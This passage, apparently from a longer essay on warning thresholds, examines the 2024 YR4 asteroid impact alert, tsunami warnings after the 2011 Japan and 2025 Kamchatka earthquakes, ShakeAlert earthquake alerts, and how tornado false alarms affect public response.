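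The network's rule uses 1% for both issuing and withdrawing an alert, but the network did not withdraw this alert as soon as the estimate fell below 1%. It kept watching for a few days, and NASA's simulations suggested that the estimate was unlikely to rise again. It sent the final notice at 0.004%, far below the level in its rule, when the chance of a return to 1% was at most 0.4%. The centres formally excluded the 2032 impact on 8 March, according to Faggioli and colleagues.

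### What people did with the notice

The network's steering committee met in Vienna on 4 February. Its minutes, IAWN (2025), list three events that would lead to another notice:

- a rise above 10%
- a fall below 1%, which would lead to an all-clear
- an estimate still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April, in which case the network would report the last known figures.

With the estimate at 1.3%, as in the first notice, the chance of it ever reaching 10% was at most 13%. The third event would have been the most awkward because telescopes would not have seen the asteroid again until about June 2028, leaving governments with an unresolved risk for three years and only four and a half years to act after that. IAWN had warned in the January notice that the estimate might reach "a couple tens of percent" by the end of the observing period, though it was more likely to fall below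 1%.

2024 YR4 met all the criteria for planning a space mission, but the agencies decided it was too early to recommend one. They expected to know much more by the end of April and, Borzych reports, thought they would lose little time by waiting. In exercises, planners had usually begun work at Torino level 1, which Borzych now calls premature. Waiting seems right for a possible impact in 2032, since three months was a small part of the time left and the agencies would most likely learn that no mission was needed. A few teams studied possible missions informally anyway. One NASA engineer advised further work on missions that could launch quickly, in case a similar asteroid faded from view while it had a 10% chance of impact.

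The notice also brought the asteroid to public attention. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact was also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might fall, because the uncertainty was large and the risk would probably soon disappear. An amateur published a fairly accurate map anyway, but a newspaper redrew it with the risk area crossing several more countries, and smaller papers copied the error. Borzych still judges that most of the coverage was accurate.

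### Alerting observers sooner

The network issued its first notice a month too late for the people who could have helped most. By then, the asteroid had faded so much that only larger telescopes could add useful positions, as Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*.

Radar was the biggest missed opportunity. It measures distance directly and can narrow the range of possible orbits far more than a few extra photographs, but it works only while an asteroid is close. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have reached 2024 YR4 until about 29 December. A radar specialist told Borzych that a text message by 28 December would have been enough for his team to try, and that they would probably have detected the asteroid. A distance measurement accurate to 1.5 km might have kept it from reaching level 1. However, NASA did not confirm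 level 1 until it had observations from 28 and 29 December, and the three people who run the radar were away for the holidays. The larger Arecibo radar, had it not collapsed in 2020, could have observed for a few days longer and achieved by 2 January the precision that other telescopes reached only in May.

An astronomer using NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii on 2 January also missed the chance to observe 2024 YR4, because nobody had told her about it. That was probably the last night on which the telescope could have detected it. The survey team that discovered the asteroid learned of its importance only in mid-January. They then searched their archive and by 17 January had found a faint trail from two days before the discovery, which improved the estimate of its orbit.

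Borzych recommends automatic alerts to observers when an asteroid reaches Torino level 1, and a standing online channel where they can coordinate. NASA and the network tried both in April 2025 with another asteroid, 2025 FA22, which stayed at level 1 for a few days. These alerts should be little burden, since only two or three asteroids a year reach that level and the recipients' job is to observe asteroids. For 2024 YR4, an alert at level 1 would still have come too late for the Goldstone radar. Warning its operators in time would have required an alert at an impact probability of about 0.05%, but the centres find hundreds of new asteroids a year with some calculated chance of impact. A better trigger for radar might combine a very low probability with the number of days before the object moves out of range, so that it disturbs operators on holiday only in urgent cases.

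### The 70% forecast

NASA's planetary defence office also had a forecast of how the estimated impact probability would change. Around the mid-January full Moon, Farnocchia simulated future observations for many orbits that fitted the data so far. Borzych reports that the simulation gave a 70% chance that the estimate would pass 1%, probably in late February or early March. The estimate passed 1% earlier than that, on 27 January.

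This forecast does not fit the *p*/*c* bound. An estimate must already be at least 0.7% to have a 70% chance of reaching 1%. Borzych does not give the impact probability on the date of the simulation. The nearest estimate is NASA's 0.55% on 21 January, more than a week later, which would allow at most a 55% chance of reaching 1%. The estimate had been rising steadily, so it was presumably below 0.55% in mid-January. If so, the impact estimate and the 70% forecast cannot both have been calibrated. Borzych does not explain the difference.

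The estimate did pass 1%, but this is little evidence for the simulation, since a forecast of 40% would also have been consistent with it. The forecast was still useful because it led NASA to prepare officials for the notice that followed. But anyone using such simulations to decide when to warn people should first do the one division needed to check them against the bound.

### Apophis in 2004

Apophis is the only other asteroid to have reached Torino level 3 or above. In December 2004 its chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 peaked at 2.7%, slightly lower than the peak for 2024 YR4. Apophis reached level 4 because it was much larger, about 335 metres across. The warning network did not yet exist, so there was no agreed rule on whom to notify.

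The Apophis alert lasted only a few days. Micheli and colleagues explain that astronomers found the asteroid in archive images from three months before its discovery, and these ruled out an impact in 2029. Astronomers also searched the archives for 2024 YR4 but found no credible image from its passes in 2016 and 2020, so they had to wait for new observations. If the 1% rule had applied in 2004 with a week's wait for confirmation, nobody would have needed to notify the UN about Apophis. The same wait would not have prevented the notice about 2024 YR4, because its estimated impact probability was higher a week after it crossed the threshold.

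### The dispute over the base rate

D'Abramo argues that figures like these greatly overstate the danger, because real impacts by large asteroids are so rare. He imagines that surveys find every asteroid that is going to hit the Earth, and that the monitoring centres put each one on their public risk lists soon after its discovery. Over a long period, he counts the real impacts and the listed asteroids of the same size. The share of listed asteroids that turn out to be real impactors, which he calls *W*, is

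*W* = *f* / *n*

where *f* is the number of impacts per year and *n* is the number of new listings per year. For asteroids of about 300 metres, he puts *W* at less than one in a million. The centres had given Apophis a chance of about 1 in 38, more than 10,000 times higher.

D'Abramo's earlier paper, *A posteriori reading of Virtual Impactors impact probability*, gives another reason to distrust the published probability. The probability changes with every batch of observations, so he asks which value to believe. But when an estimate is revised as evidence arrives, each value can be correct for the evidence available at the time, and the latest value uses the most evidence.

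*W* is a sensible estimate for someone who knows only that an asteroid of a certain size is on the list, but the centres know more than that. Suppose that 999 listed asteroids each have a one-in-a-million chance of impact and one has a 3% chance. The average is about 0.003%, which would be the wrong figure to use for the last asteroid. *W* would also rise if the centres stopped listing the least likely cases, even though no orbit had changed. A notification rule could not use *W*, because it is the same for every listed asteroid of a given size.

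The published calculation also accounts for the rarity of impacts, which are rare because the Earth is a small target, by measuring how little of the strip the Earth covers. An orbit that hits the Earth is no rarer than a neighbouring one that misses by 100,000 km, so once observations show that an asteroid will pass somewhere on a strip that includes the Earth, the low base rate of impacts is no further reason to expect a miss.

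D'Abramo points out that *W* for Apophis was close to the low probability the centres later calculated. This is weak support, because an asteroid with a true 2.7% chance of impact also misses about 97 times in 100.

His concern has more force in the first hours after a discovery, when astronomers may not even know how far away the object is. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* (2015) examines 2004 AS1, whose four discovery observations spanned 71 minutes. The object seemed close to the Earth, with a calculated impact probability of around 10%, but it was much farther away and the observations had large errors. The paper repeats the calculation with several starting assumptions, including one drawn from the known asteroid population. With the standard allowance for measurement error, all of them gave roughly 10%. When the allowance was increased by half, the probability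 fell considerably under the population assumption, but one of the other assumptions still gave 12%. A realistic base rate therefore helped only when combined with a realistic allowance for error. When 2024 YR4 crossed 1%, the centres had more than 200 observations over a month, so the starting assumption should have mattered much less.

The frequency of such alerts is another check on the published figures. Farnocchia calculates that, since asteroids of this size hit about once in 5,000 years, a 1% chance of impact should come up about once in 50 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one such alert in the 20 years after Apophis was about one in three, so 2024 YR4 is no evidence that the published figures are too high. Apophis is harder to explain. By D'Abramo's approximation, an asteroid that large hits about once in 57,000 years, so a 1% alert should come up about once in 570 years.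 The chance of seeing one within 20 years would be about 3.5%. However, the centres look a century ahead, so the early years of a search can turn up impactors due at any time in that century, which could raise the chance to as much as 16%.

Two alerts can't settle the matter. As with other rare dangers, the revisions of the many lower estimates would be a better test.

### The Moon

After astronomers had ruled out an impact with the Earth, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032 rose to 3.8%, and then to 4.3% in June 2025. This was higher than the peak for the Earth, but the notification rule did not cover lunar impacts. Deen and Lam cite research suggesting that debris from such an impact could endanger the Earth, and Borzych mentions possible effects on spacecraft.

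The network's steering committee settled the question on 25 and 26 February 2026. Its summary, IAWN (2026), records that impacts on bodies other than the Earth do not require formal alerts. The network will instead publish information on its website and in its regular reports to the UN, and may issue a higher level of notice if people are in danger. This reserves formal alerts for cases in which governments may have to protect their own populations. The exception for people in danger would cover astronauts on the Moon, but it is unclear what the network would do if the main danger were to satellites.

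The committee decided this before it knew the results of that month's James Webb Space Telescope observations. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) gives a miss distance of 22,900 ± 800 km. ESA also announced in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) that the risk was over. Before the Webb result, Deen and Lam had used faint marks in 2016 images to predict a distance of about 22,000 km, but they presented the detection as unconfirmed. According to Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, the Webb data exclude an impact with either the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

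### More asteroids and more alerts

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope due to launch no earlier than September 2027, should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys. The specialists Borzych consulted gave different estimates of how many level 1 events would result, ranging from several a year to one a month. More discoveries mean more asteroids with some chance of impact, but the new instruments may also help rule out many of them quickly. NEO Surveyor would probably have found 2024 YR4 a month or two earlier, giving observers more time to refine its orbit.

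At the 1% threshold, the number of notices will depend heavily on the minimum asteroid size. By D'Abramo's approximation, an asteroid of at least 10 metres hits the Earth about once in 13 years. If surveys found every such asteroid long before impact, calibrated estimates could lead to as many as eight notices a year. With a minimum of 20 metres there would be at most about three in two years, and with 50 metres at most about one in six years. Surveys are still far from finding every small impactor in advance. Astronomers discovered 2008 TC3 only the day before it hit. As surveys improve, the network may have to choose between sending routine notices about objects little more than 10 metres across and raising its minimum size.

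## Earthquake and tsunami warnings based on a first magnitude

Astronomers had weeks to refine their estimate for 2024 YR4, but a tsunami service may have three minutes after an earthquake off a populated coast. Its first estimate of the magnitude largely determines who gets a warning and how serious the warning sounds. That estimate is often too low for the very largest earthquakes.

### How seismologists estimate a magnitude

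The best measure of an earthquake's size is its moment magnitude, which depends on how much of a fault slipped and how far. Each additional unit means an earthquake about 32 times larger. Calculating moment magnitude takes time, so the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA), which issues Japan's tsunami warnings, starts with a quicker measure. JMA's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains that the quick magnitude comes from the strongest shaking in waves with periods of up to about five seconds, and is ready in about three minutes. Moment magnitude also uses much slower waves, and takes about 15 minutes because it needs ten minutes of recordings.

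Above a magnitude of about 8, a larger earthquake produces stronger slow waves, but its fast waves are almost the same as those of a smaller one. The quick magnitude is based on the fast waves, so it saturates and barely rises as earthquakes get larger.

The fault may also still be breaking when the first estimate comes out. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) compared JMA's second-by-second magnitudes for three Japanese earthquakes with later reconstructions of how each one grew. The estimates followed the growth with a short delay and did not predict the final size. A study of earthquakes between magnitudes 4 and 8 found that small and large ones begin alike, contrary to some seismologists' argument that the first few seconds reveal how large an earthquake will become. Minson and colleagues accept a weaker kind of prediction. Because earthquakes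 tend to build up and die down symmetrically, one that is still building up after three seconds will probably last at least six.

### Japan, 11 March 2011

The earthquake began at 14:46, and three minutes later JMA estimated its magnitude at 7.9. The final figure was 9.0, which corresponds to about 45 times as much energy. Research had led JMA to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region, so 7.9 looked right and the agency accepted it. The table gives the wave heights JMA then forecast for four stretches of coast.

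| Time | Main evidence | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima | Aomori (Pacific coast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | First magnitude of 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m | 1 m |
| 15:14 | A buoy 10 km offshore | over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| 15:31 | Buoys and coastal gauges | over 10 m | over 10 m | over 10 m | 8 m |

JMA should have been able to correct its first figure using moment magnitude after about 15 minutes, but the shaking had exceeded the range of most of Japan's broadband seismometers, which record slow waves. JMA had to wait for a buoy to rise before it could see the size of the tsunami. It also had no established procedure for using pressure gauges farther out to sea, which could have detected the wave sooner. Seismic records from around the world gave a magnitude of 8.8 about 50 minutes after the earthquake, when JMA had already raised its forecasts twice.

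Coastal gauges recorded waves of 8.0 to 9.3 metres before the sea damaged them or cut off their data, and the waves left marks as high as 16 metres at Ofunato. About 20,000 people died or went missing.

The alert level was more accurate than the numbers. JMA's highest category, the major tsunami warning, then began at a forecast of 3 metres, so Miyagi, Iwate and Fukushima qualified for it from the start. Of the four coasts, only Aomori began in a lower category. But people could also compare a forecast of 3 metres with the height of their seawall. JMA staff concluded that the low forecasts may have made some people think the walls would hold, and possibly delayed evacuation. They thought reports of a first wave of only 0.2 metres may have had the same effect. Akira Nagai, who headed the agency's earthquake and tsunami observations, was more definite and acknowledged that the mistaken forecast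 "led to a slow evacuation", according to Cyranoski in *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*. Neither account estimates how many people delayed, so they can't show how many lives a better first forecast would have saved.

### Replacing numbers with words

After the disaster, JMA concluded that it could not count on correcting a low first warning, because a power cut might stop the update from reaching people. It introduced new rules in March 2013. The agency still aims to issue its first warning within about three minutes, but it now checks whether the quick magnitude could be too low, using evidence such as the strength of the slow waves and the size of the area that shook strongly. One of the new methods gives a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds when applied to the 2011 recordings.

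If the first estimate of the magnitude may be too low, JMA bases the warning on the largest earthquake expected in the area or on a preset maximum magnitude. It then describes the expected waves as "huge" or "high" instead of giving a height. It may also tell people to expect a tsunami as large as the one in 2011. JMA gives heights in metres about 15 minutes after the earthquake, once it has better data.

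"Huge" covers every height above 3 metres, so it is less informative than an accurate height would be. The missing detail matters little in the first 15 minutes, when everyone near the shore should do the same thing whether the tsunami is 4 metres high or 14.

JMA also added a safety margin to its tsunami height forecasts. It cut the number of height classes from eight to five and now announces the top of each class, so a forecast of 3.5 metres becomes a warning of 5 metres. While a warning is in force and the observed waves are still small, JMA reports "currently observing" instead of a height. It withholds this accurate information because the largest wave may come several hours after the first.

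### Kamchatka, July 2025

The next earthquake of comparable size, with a final magnitude of 8.8, struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 29 July 2025. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) and the messages after it show that the first figure was again too low. The centre sends forecasts to governments around the Pacific, which decide on their own alerts. AFP's *Japan warns of tsunami waves up to 1m after quake* (2025) reports JMA's first advisory.

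| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:25 | The earthquake begins |
| 23:34 | The Pacific centre estimates 8.0 and reports possible hazardous waves in Russia and Japan, without heights |
| 23:37 | JMA issues an advisory for waves of up to 1 m |
| 23:58 | Estimated arrival of the first wave at Petropavlovsk, Kamchatka |
| 00:16 | The centre raises the magnitude to 8.7, with waves above 3 m possible in Russia and 1–3 m in Japan, Hawaii and Guam |
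| 01:07 | The centre adds Ecuador to the places where waves could exceed 3 m and lowers the forecast for Guam to 0.3–1 m |

The larger magnitude came 18 minutes after the first wave was due at Petropavlovsk, but 76 minutes before it was due at Kushiro in northern Japan and five hours before it was due in Hawaii. JMA tripled its forecast to 3 metres (Interaksyon, 2025). A low first figure is therefore most dangerous close to the earthquake, where people may have to act on it before anyone can revise it. The centre's first message had at least listed Russia as threatened, and it gave no wave height that could have reassured anyone.

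Officials recorded waves of 3 to 4 metres in parts of Kamchatka. The National Weather Service's *29 July 2025, Mw 8.8, Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia Tsunami* adds that water splashed up to 18 or 19 metres above sea level at two places near the source. The town of Severo-Kurilsk, which a tsunami devastated in 1952, suffered much less this time. It had moved from its original site, which the water would have flooded, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025). The protection from moving the town did not depend on an accurate magnitude estimate.

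Farther away, some forecasts were too high. The largest wave the weather service lists for Ecuador was 1.04 metres, in the Galápagos, where the forecast range had included waves of more than 3 metres. Hawaii's largest was 1.74 metres, within the forecast range.

The long travel times also allowed some places to use an intermediate alert level. In a separate message for Guam, where a wave could arrive no sooner than five hours after the earthquake, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center kept a "watch" in place while it evaluated the threat. It told people to consider what they would do if it raised the level. Scientific American reported that the American warning system also used an intermediate level when lowering alerts. It moved coasts from Hawaii to Alaska and the mainland to an advisory, which still tells people to expect strong currents, instead of going straight to an all-clear.

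A forecast above 1 metre anywhere in the region is also the threshold for considering an official review. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's draft assessment, *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025), includes questionnaire responses from 30 of 46 Pacific states. Ten reported evacuations, and 62% had begun to respond within 30 minutes of receiving an official warning. More than half had acted before the Pacific centre's messages reached them, using their own seismic monitoring. The draft's summary describes the warnings as timely but doesn't discuss the low first magnitude, and it relies on national authorities' accounts of their own performance. Kong (2026), in *Review of IOC Post-Event Assessment Process & Questionnaire Process*, notes that the Kamchatka report lacked findings and recommendations, although the draft does list some general areas for improvement.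 The commission's expert teams recommended keeping the 1-metre threshold and adding preliminary findings to future reports.

### ShakeAlert and the time that strong shaking allows

Warnings of the shaking itself have to go out within seconds. The waves that usually carry the strongest shaking travel at about 3.5 km a second, much more slowly than a phone signal. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates for the American west coast, uses the nearest seismometers to estimate where an earthquake is and how large it has become. It then calculates the expected shaking at each place and alerts users where it exceeds their threshold.

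When ShakeAlert estimates a magnitude of at least 5, it sends emergency alerts to phones in areas where it predicts an intensity of at least 4, or light shaking. Japan's system also uses an intensity of 4, but on a different scale, where 4 corresponds to about 6 or 7 on the American scale, so Americans get alerts for much weaker shaking.

In December 2024 a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 km east of Carson City, Nevada. ShakeAlert sent its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, and the strong waves would have taken about 18 seconds to reach the city. People there had less than two seconds of warning, even if their phones received the alert instantly, and people closer to the earthquake had none.

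Faster computers would help only a little. In their 2018 study, Minson and colleagues imagined a system that measured an earthquake's current size exactly and without delay. They expressed shaking as a percentage of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, with 2% for light shaking and 20% for very strong shaking. To forecast 2% shaking 100 km away, the system needs about four seconds to determine that the earthquake will reach magnitude 6.7. The strong waves take almost 29 seconds to travel that far, which leaves about 25 seconds of warning. To forecast 10% shaking 65 km away, it needs about 18 seconds to identify a magnitude 8 earthquake, and by then the waves have almost arrived.

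They also simulated a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off the coast of northern California and breaks the San Andreas fault southwards to San Francisco. This is a favourable case for a warning because the earthquake begins far from the city.

| Shaking that triggers an alert in San Francisco | Warning before that level of shaking arrives |
|---|---|
| 2% of *g* | 48 seconds |
| 5% | 33 seconds |
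| 10% | 19 seconds |
| 20% | 8 seconds |

Someone worried only about shaking of 20% could choose an alert at 2% and get almost a minute of warning before the dangerous shaking arrived. But that alert goes out 20 seconds into the earthquake, when the magnitude has reached only 7. Most earthquakes that reach magnitude 7 stop before they become an 8, so most alerts at the lower threshold will be false alarms for this person.

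### Who should accept more false alarms

*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) removes the problem of timing by assuming a hypothetical system that has an earthquake's final magnitude and extent the moment it begins. The system still makes mistakes because shaking can vary greatly between two earthquakes of the same size and at the same distance from a place, typically by a factor of about two either way. The study simulated ten million earthquakes and a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of *g*.

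| Chance of damaging shaking that triggers an alert | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

Sending an alert only when the chance of damage reaches 50% misses 72% of damaging earthquakes. An earthquake one magnitude smaller shakes the ground about half as hard, but there are ten times as many of them. The small share that shake a place much harder than expected are therefore numerous enough to account for most of the damaging shaking.

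The right threshold depends on what it costs to respond, as in the cost–loss rule. If the avoidable damage costs 100 times as much as the protective step, alerts at a 50% chance save 28% of the avoidable loss. Alerts at a 5% chance save 80%, even though 79% of them are false. Getting under a desk takes little effort, and a train operator can slow down and then resume normal speed. USGS also suggests putting down saws and hazardous chemicals. But an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so early warning may be of little use there.

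A person in California need not receive many extra alerts. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* reports that if damaging shaking occurs twice a decade, having an excellent chance of a warning beforehand would probably mean four false alarms a decade. This calculation assumes that people still respond to alerts after false alarms.

The case for low thresholds also applies mainly to systems that base their warnings on magnitude. Minson and colleagues note that newer methods forecast shaking directly from shaking already recorded nearby, which could reduce the errors.

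### An earthquake that never happened

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, but no earthquake had occurred. Phones received the alert as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed source, and the USGS cancelled it several minutes later (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*). California lawmakers demanded an explanation.

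USGS (2026) traced the error to five seismometers near the California–Nevada border. A communications fault between Reno and the processing centres produced false readings from three of the seismometers. The fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards did not catch this combination of faults and noise.

A slightly higher magnitude threshold would not have prevented this alert, since 5.9 was well above the minimum. The software had treated five readings as evidence of an earthquake, but three of them came from the same technical fault, so together they were little better evidence than one reading. Requiring agreement from stations that use separate communication links would guard against such errors better than requiring more stations. But each second of delay adds about 3.5 km to the radius of the area that gets no warning. Nobody can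 check an alert by hand within seconds, so the safeguards have to be automatic. The USGS says it is changing how the software recognises false readings while keeping the alerts extremely fast.

### A safety margin for scattered readings

Suppose a service wants to alert people to every earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more. Its first readings scatter evenly around the true magnitude in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If it sets the trigger at 7.0, it will miss half of the earthquakes whose true magnitude is exactly 7.0, because half of their readings are too low. On a bell curve, 95% of readings lie above a point 1.64 standard deviations below the true value. To catch 95% of these earthquakes, the trigger should therefore be

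7.0 − 1.64 × 0.3 ≈ 6.5

An earthquake with a reading of 7.0 is probably smaller than 7.0. Earthquakes of true magnitude 6.7 and 7.3 are equally likely to give that reading, but there are about four times as many of magnitude 6.7. The margin of half a unit does not mean that readings are usually too low.

To find the average, let *m* be the reading, *M* the true magnitude and *σ* the standard deviation. The frequency of earthquakes falls in proportion to 10<sup>−*M*</sup>, and the chance that one of them gives the reading *m* is proportional to exp(−(*m* − *M*)<sup>2</sup> / 2*σ*<sup>2</sup>). Multiplying the two gives another bell curve of the same width, centred on

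*m* − *σ*<sup>2</sup> ln 10 = 7.0 − 0.09 × 2.3 ≈ 6.8

Only about one in four earthquakes with a reading of exactly 7.0 actually has a magnitude of at least 7.0. Of those with a reading of 6.5, fewer than one in a hundred do. The next table shows how this affects the service over a period with 100 earthquakes of at least 7.0.

| Trigger | Alerts | Hits | False alarms | Missed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
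| 7.0 | 127 | 81 | 46 | 19 |
| 6.5 | 401 | 99 | 302 | 1 |

The safety margin prevents 18 missed warnings but causes 256 extra false alarms. That is a good tradeoff if people only have to get under a desk, but a poor one if each alert shuts down a reactor.

If the service publishes 6.8 as its best estimate when the instruments read 7.0, it must also convert the trigger from a reading of 6.5 to a corrected value of about 6.3. If it used a trigger of 7.0 with the corrected estimates, an alert would require a reading of 7.2, and the service would issue alerts for only about a quarter of earthquakes with a true magnitude of 7.0.

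### Readings that reach a ceiling

The downward correction is wrong when the measure saturates. Suppose a quick magnitude is exact up to 8.0 but reads 8.0 for every larger earthquake. Earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so about a third of those that read 8.0 are at least 8.5, and one in ten is at least 9.0. The average true magnitude of all those that read 8.0 is 8.0 + 1 / ln 10, or about 8.4. The service should therefore raise the estimate by 0.4, whereas correcting for random scatter of 0.3 would lower it by 0.2.

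Even magnitude 8.4 may be too low an estimate for a first tsunami warning. A magnitude 9 earthquake is about eight times as large, and a one-in-ten chance of one is easily enough to justify sending people uphill. This supports JMA's decision to assume the largest plausible earthquake when its rapid magnitude estimate may have saturated.

Readings near 8 both vary randomly and saturate, so the figure alone does not show which correction to make. A reading of 7.9 could come from a 7.7 with a small error or from a 9.0. The earthquakes of 2011 and 2025 can't show how often each happens, because they are famous for having turned out so large. JMA gets separate evidence by checking the slow waves. If these are no stronger than expected from a magnitude 8 earthquake, JMA can treat the reading as an ordinary noisy one. If they are much stronger, the quick figure is only a minimum.

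## Tornado warnings and how people respond to false alarms

A very large earthquake tests a warning threshold perhaps once in a generation, but American forecasters issue about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*. With that many warnings, researchers can count false alarms and missed tornadoes, and study whether people stop responding after many false alarms.

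### How forecasters decide and how they score

Local offices of the National Weather Service issue tornado warnings. Forecasters base the decision on radar images, reports from the ground, atmospheric conditions and their knowledge of how storms develop, rather than on any single reading. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) notes that some also go by instinct. The threshold for a warning is how much evidence a forecaster requires, so it can change without any change to the rules.

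A tornado warning covers a stated area and period and gives no probability. People in houses should take shelter there at once, while people in cars or mobile homes should find shelter elsewhere. The service counts the warning as a false alarm unless it confirms a tornado in that area during that period. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, point out that false alarms therefore include warnings where a tornado touched down at a different place or time, and those where nobody could confirm what had happened. By this definition, about 74% of warnings in the five years to January 2014 were false alarms, according to Trainor and colleagues.

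Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, analysed the official records from 1986 to 2016. In 2016, 50% of tornadoes had a warning before they formed, 14% had one only after they were on the ground, and 36% had none. For warnings issued before the tornado formed, the average lead time in 2012–16 was 15.6 minutes.

For a long time, the official average lead time was a less useful figure because it counted every tornado without an advance warning as zero minutes. It therefore equalled the share of tornadoes with an advance warning multiplied by the average lead time for those tornadoes. That share rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011. With an average lead time of 18.8 minutes for tornadoes with an advance warning, the official figure comes to about 5 minutes for 1986 and about 13 for 2011. The service was warning of many more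 tornadoes, but people who got an advance warning had no more time than before. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites a similar change in lead times as an improvement in forecasting.

### A higher threshold after Joplin

In May 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, despite warnings that LeClerc describes as timely and accurate. Davies (2011) reports in *Do we warn too much* that a nurse at a Joplin hospital said she and her colleagues heard sirens so often that they were "tone deaf" to them. After the disaster there were calls for fewer false alarms. NOAA had been more relaxed about false alarms in 2005, when the Weather Service was missing its target for them. It cited surveys in which emergency managers and the media found more false alarms "tolerable" in return for better detection and longer lead times.

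The figures changed abruptly in 2012. The table gives averages of Brooks and Correia's yearly figures.

| Share of tornadoes with | 2008–11 | 2012–16 |
|---|---|---|
| A warning before the tornado formed | 66% | 53% |
| A warning only while it was on the ground | 9% | 12% |
| No warning | 25% | 35% |

The false alarm ratio also fell, and the average lead time for tornadoes warned in advance dropped by about three minutes from its long-run level of 18.8 minutes.

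Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters had raised their warning threshold without getting better or worse at recognising tornadoes. In their model, the evidence for storms that produce tornadoes overlaps with the evidence for storms that don't, like the eye-pressure readings in the earlier glaucoma example. Less overlap means greater skill, and the overlap hardly changed. The tornadoes in the two periods were also similar, and differences in their strength explain less than a tenth of the fall in advance warnings. The record for severe thunderstorm warnings, where nobody was pressing forecasters to reduce false alarms, shows little or no change in 2012.

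Forecasters also cut the usual length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30, which caused part of the loss. A 30-minute warning can't give a 40-minute lead time, and it may expire before the tornado forms. Brooks and Correia still consider the higher threshold the more important cause.

Their model gives a rough idea of the exchange. It assumes that one in ten of the storms forecasters consider produces a tornado. If the false alarm ratio was 75% before 2012 and skill stayed constant, the fall in advance warnings implies these numbers for every 100 tornadoes:

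| | Before 2012 | From 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with an advance warning | 66 | 53 |
| False alarms | 197 | 121 |
| False alarm ratio | 75% | 70% |

Forecasters avoided about six false alarms for each tornado they no longer warned about in advance. Counting only these direct effects, the change was worthwhile if losing one warning did less harm than six false alarms. Brooks and Correia know of no study that has estimated these two harms.

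Most of the lost warnings were for weak tornadoes, which reduces the harm. For many years after 2000, about 90% of tornadoes rated 3 on the 0-to-5 damage scale had an advance warning, compared with 60–70% of those rated 0 or 1. Lead times fell for tornadoes of every strength, but Brooks and Correia cite research in which deaths fell as lead times rose to 15 minutes, with little or no benefit beyond that. A drop in the average from 19 minutes to 16 may therefore have caused few extra deaths, though many people could still have had only five minutes.

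The balance has since continued to favour fewer false alarms. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (2025) found that the service met its false alarm target in nine of the last 12 years but consistently missed its targets for detection and lead time. A weak tornado in an empty field counts as much towards these targets as one that destroys a town, because the targets take no account of a tornado's strength (Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway, *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, 2024).

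### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Reducing false alarms could save lives, even when the trade-off looks poor on paper, if it made people more likely to take shelter. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this with a regression on tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, after controlling for factors such as tornado strength and the length of advance warning. Trainor and colleagues, citing an earlier paper by Simmons and Sutter, put the increase at 29–40% where ratios are high.

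The casualty records do not show whether anyone heard a warning and ignored it. Places with many false alarms may be dangerous for other reasons. Lim and colleagues describe the American Southeast as having many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which raise concern about false alarms. It also has many mobile homes, which offer poor protection. Unless a regression accounts for all such differences, its estimate of deaths due to false alarms will include some that had other causes.

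Within weeks of each of 17 storms between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in the affected county to ask what people had done. They completed 804 interviews and compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over the previous three years. An increase of ten percentage points in the ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. If 70% of people would otherwise have acted, that would reduce the share to about 66%. The same increase was associated with about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

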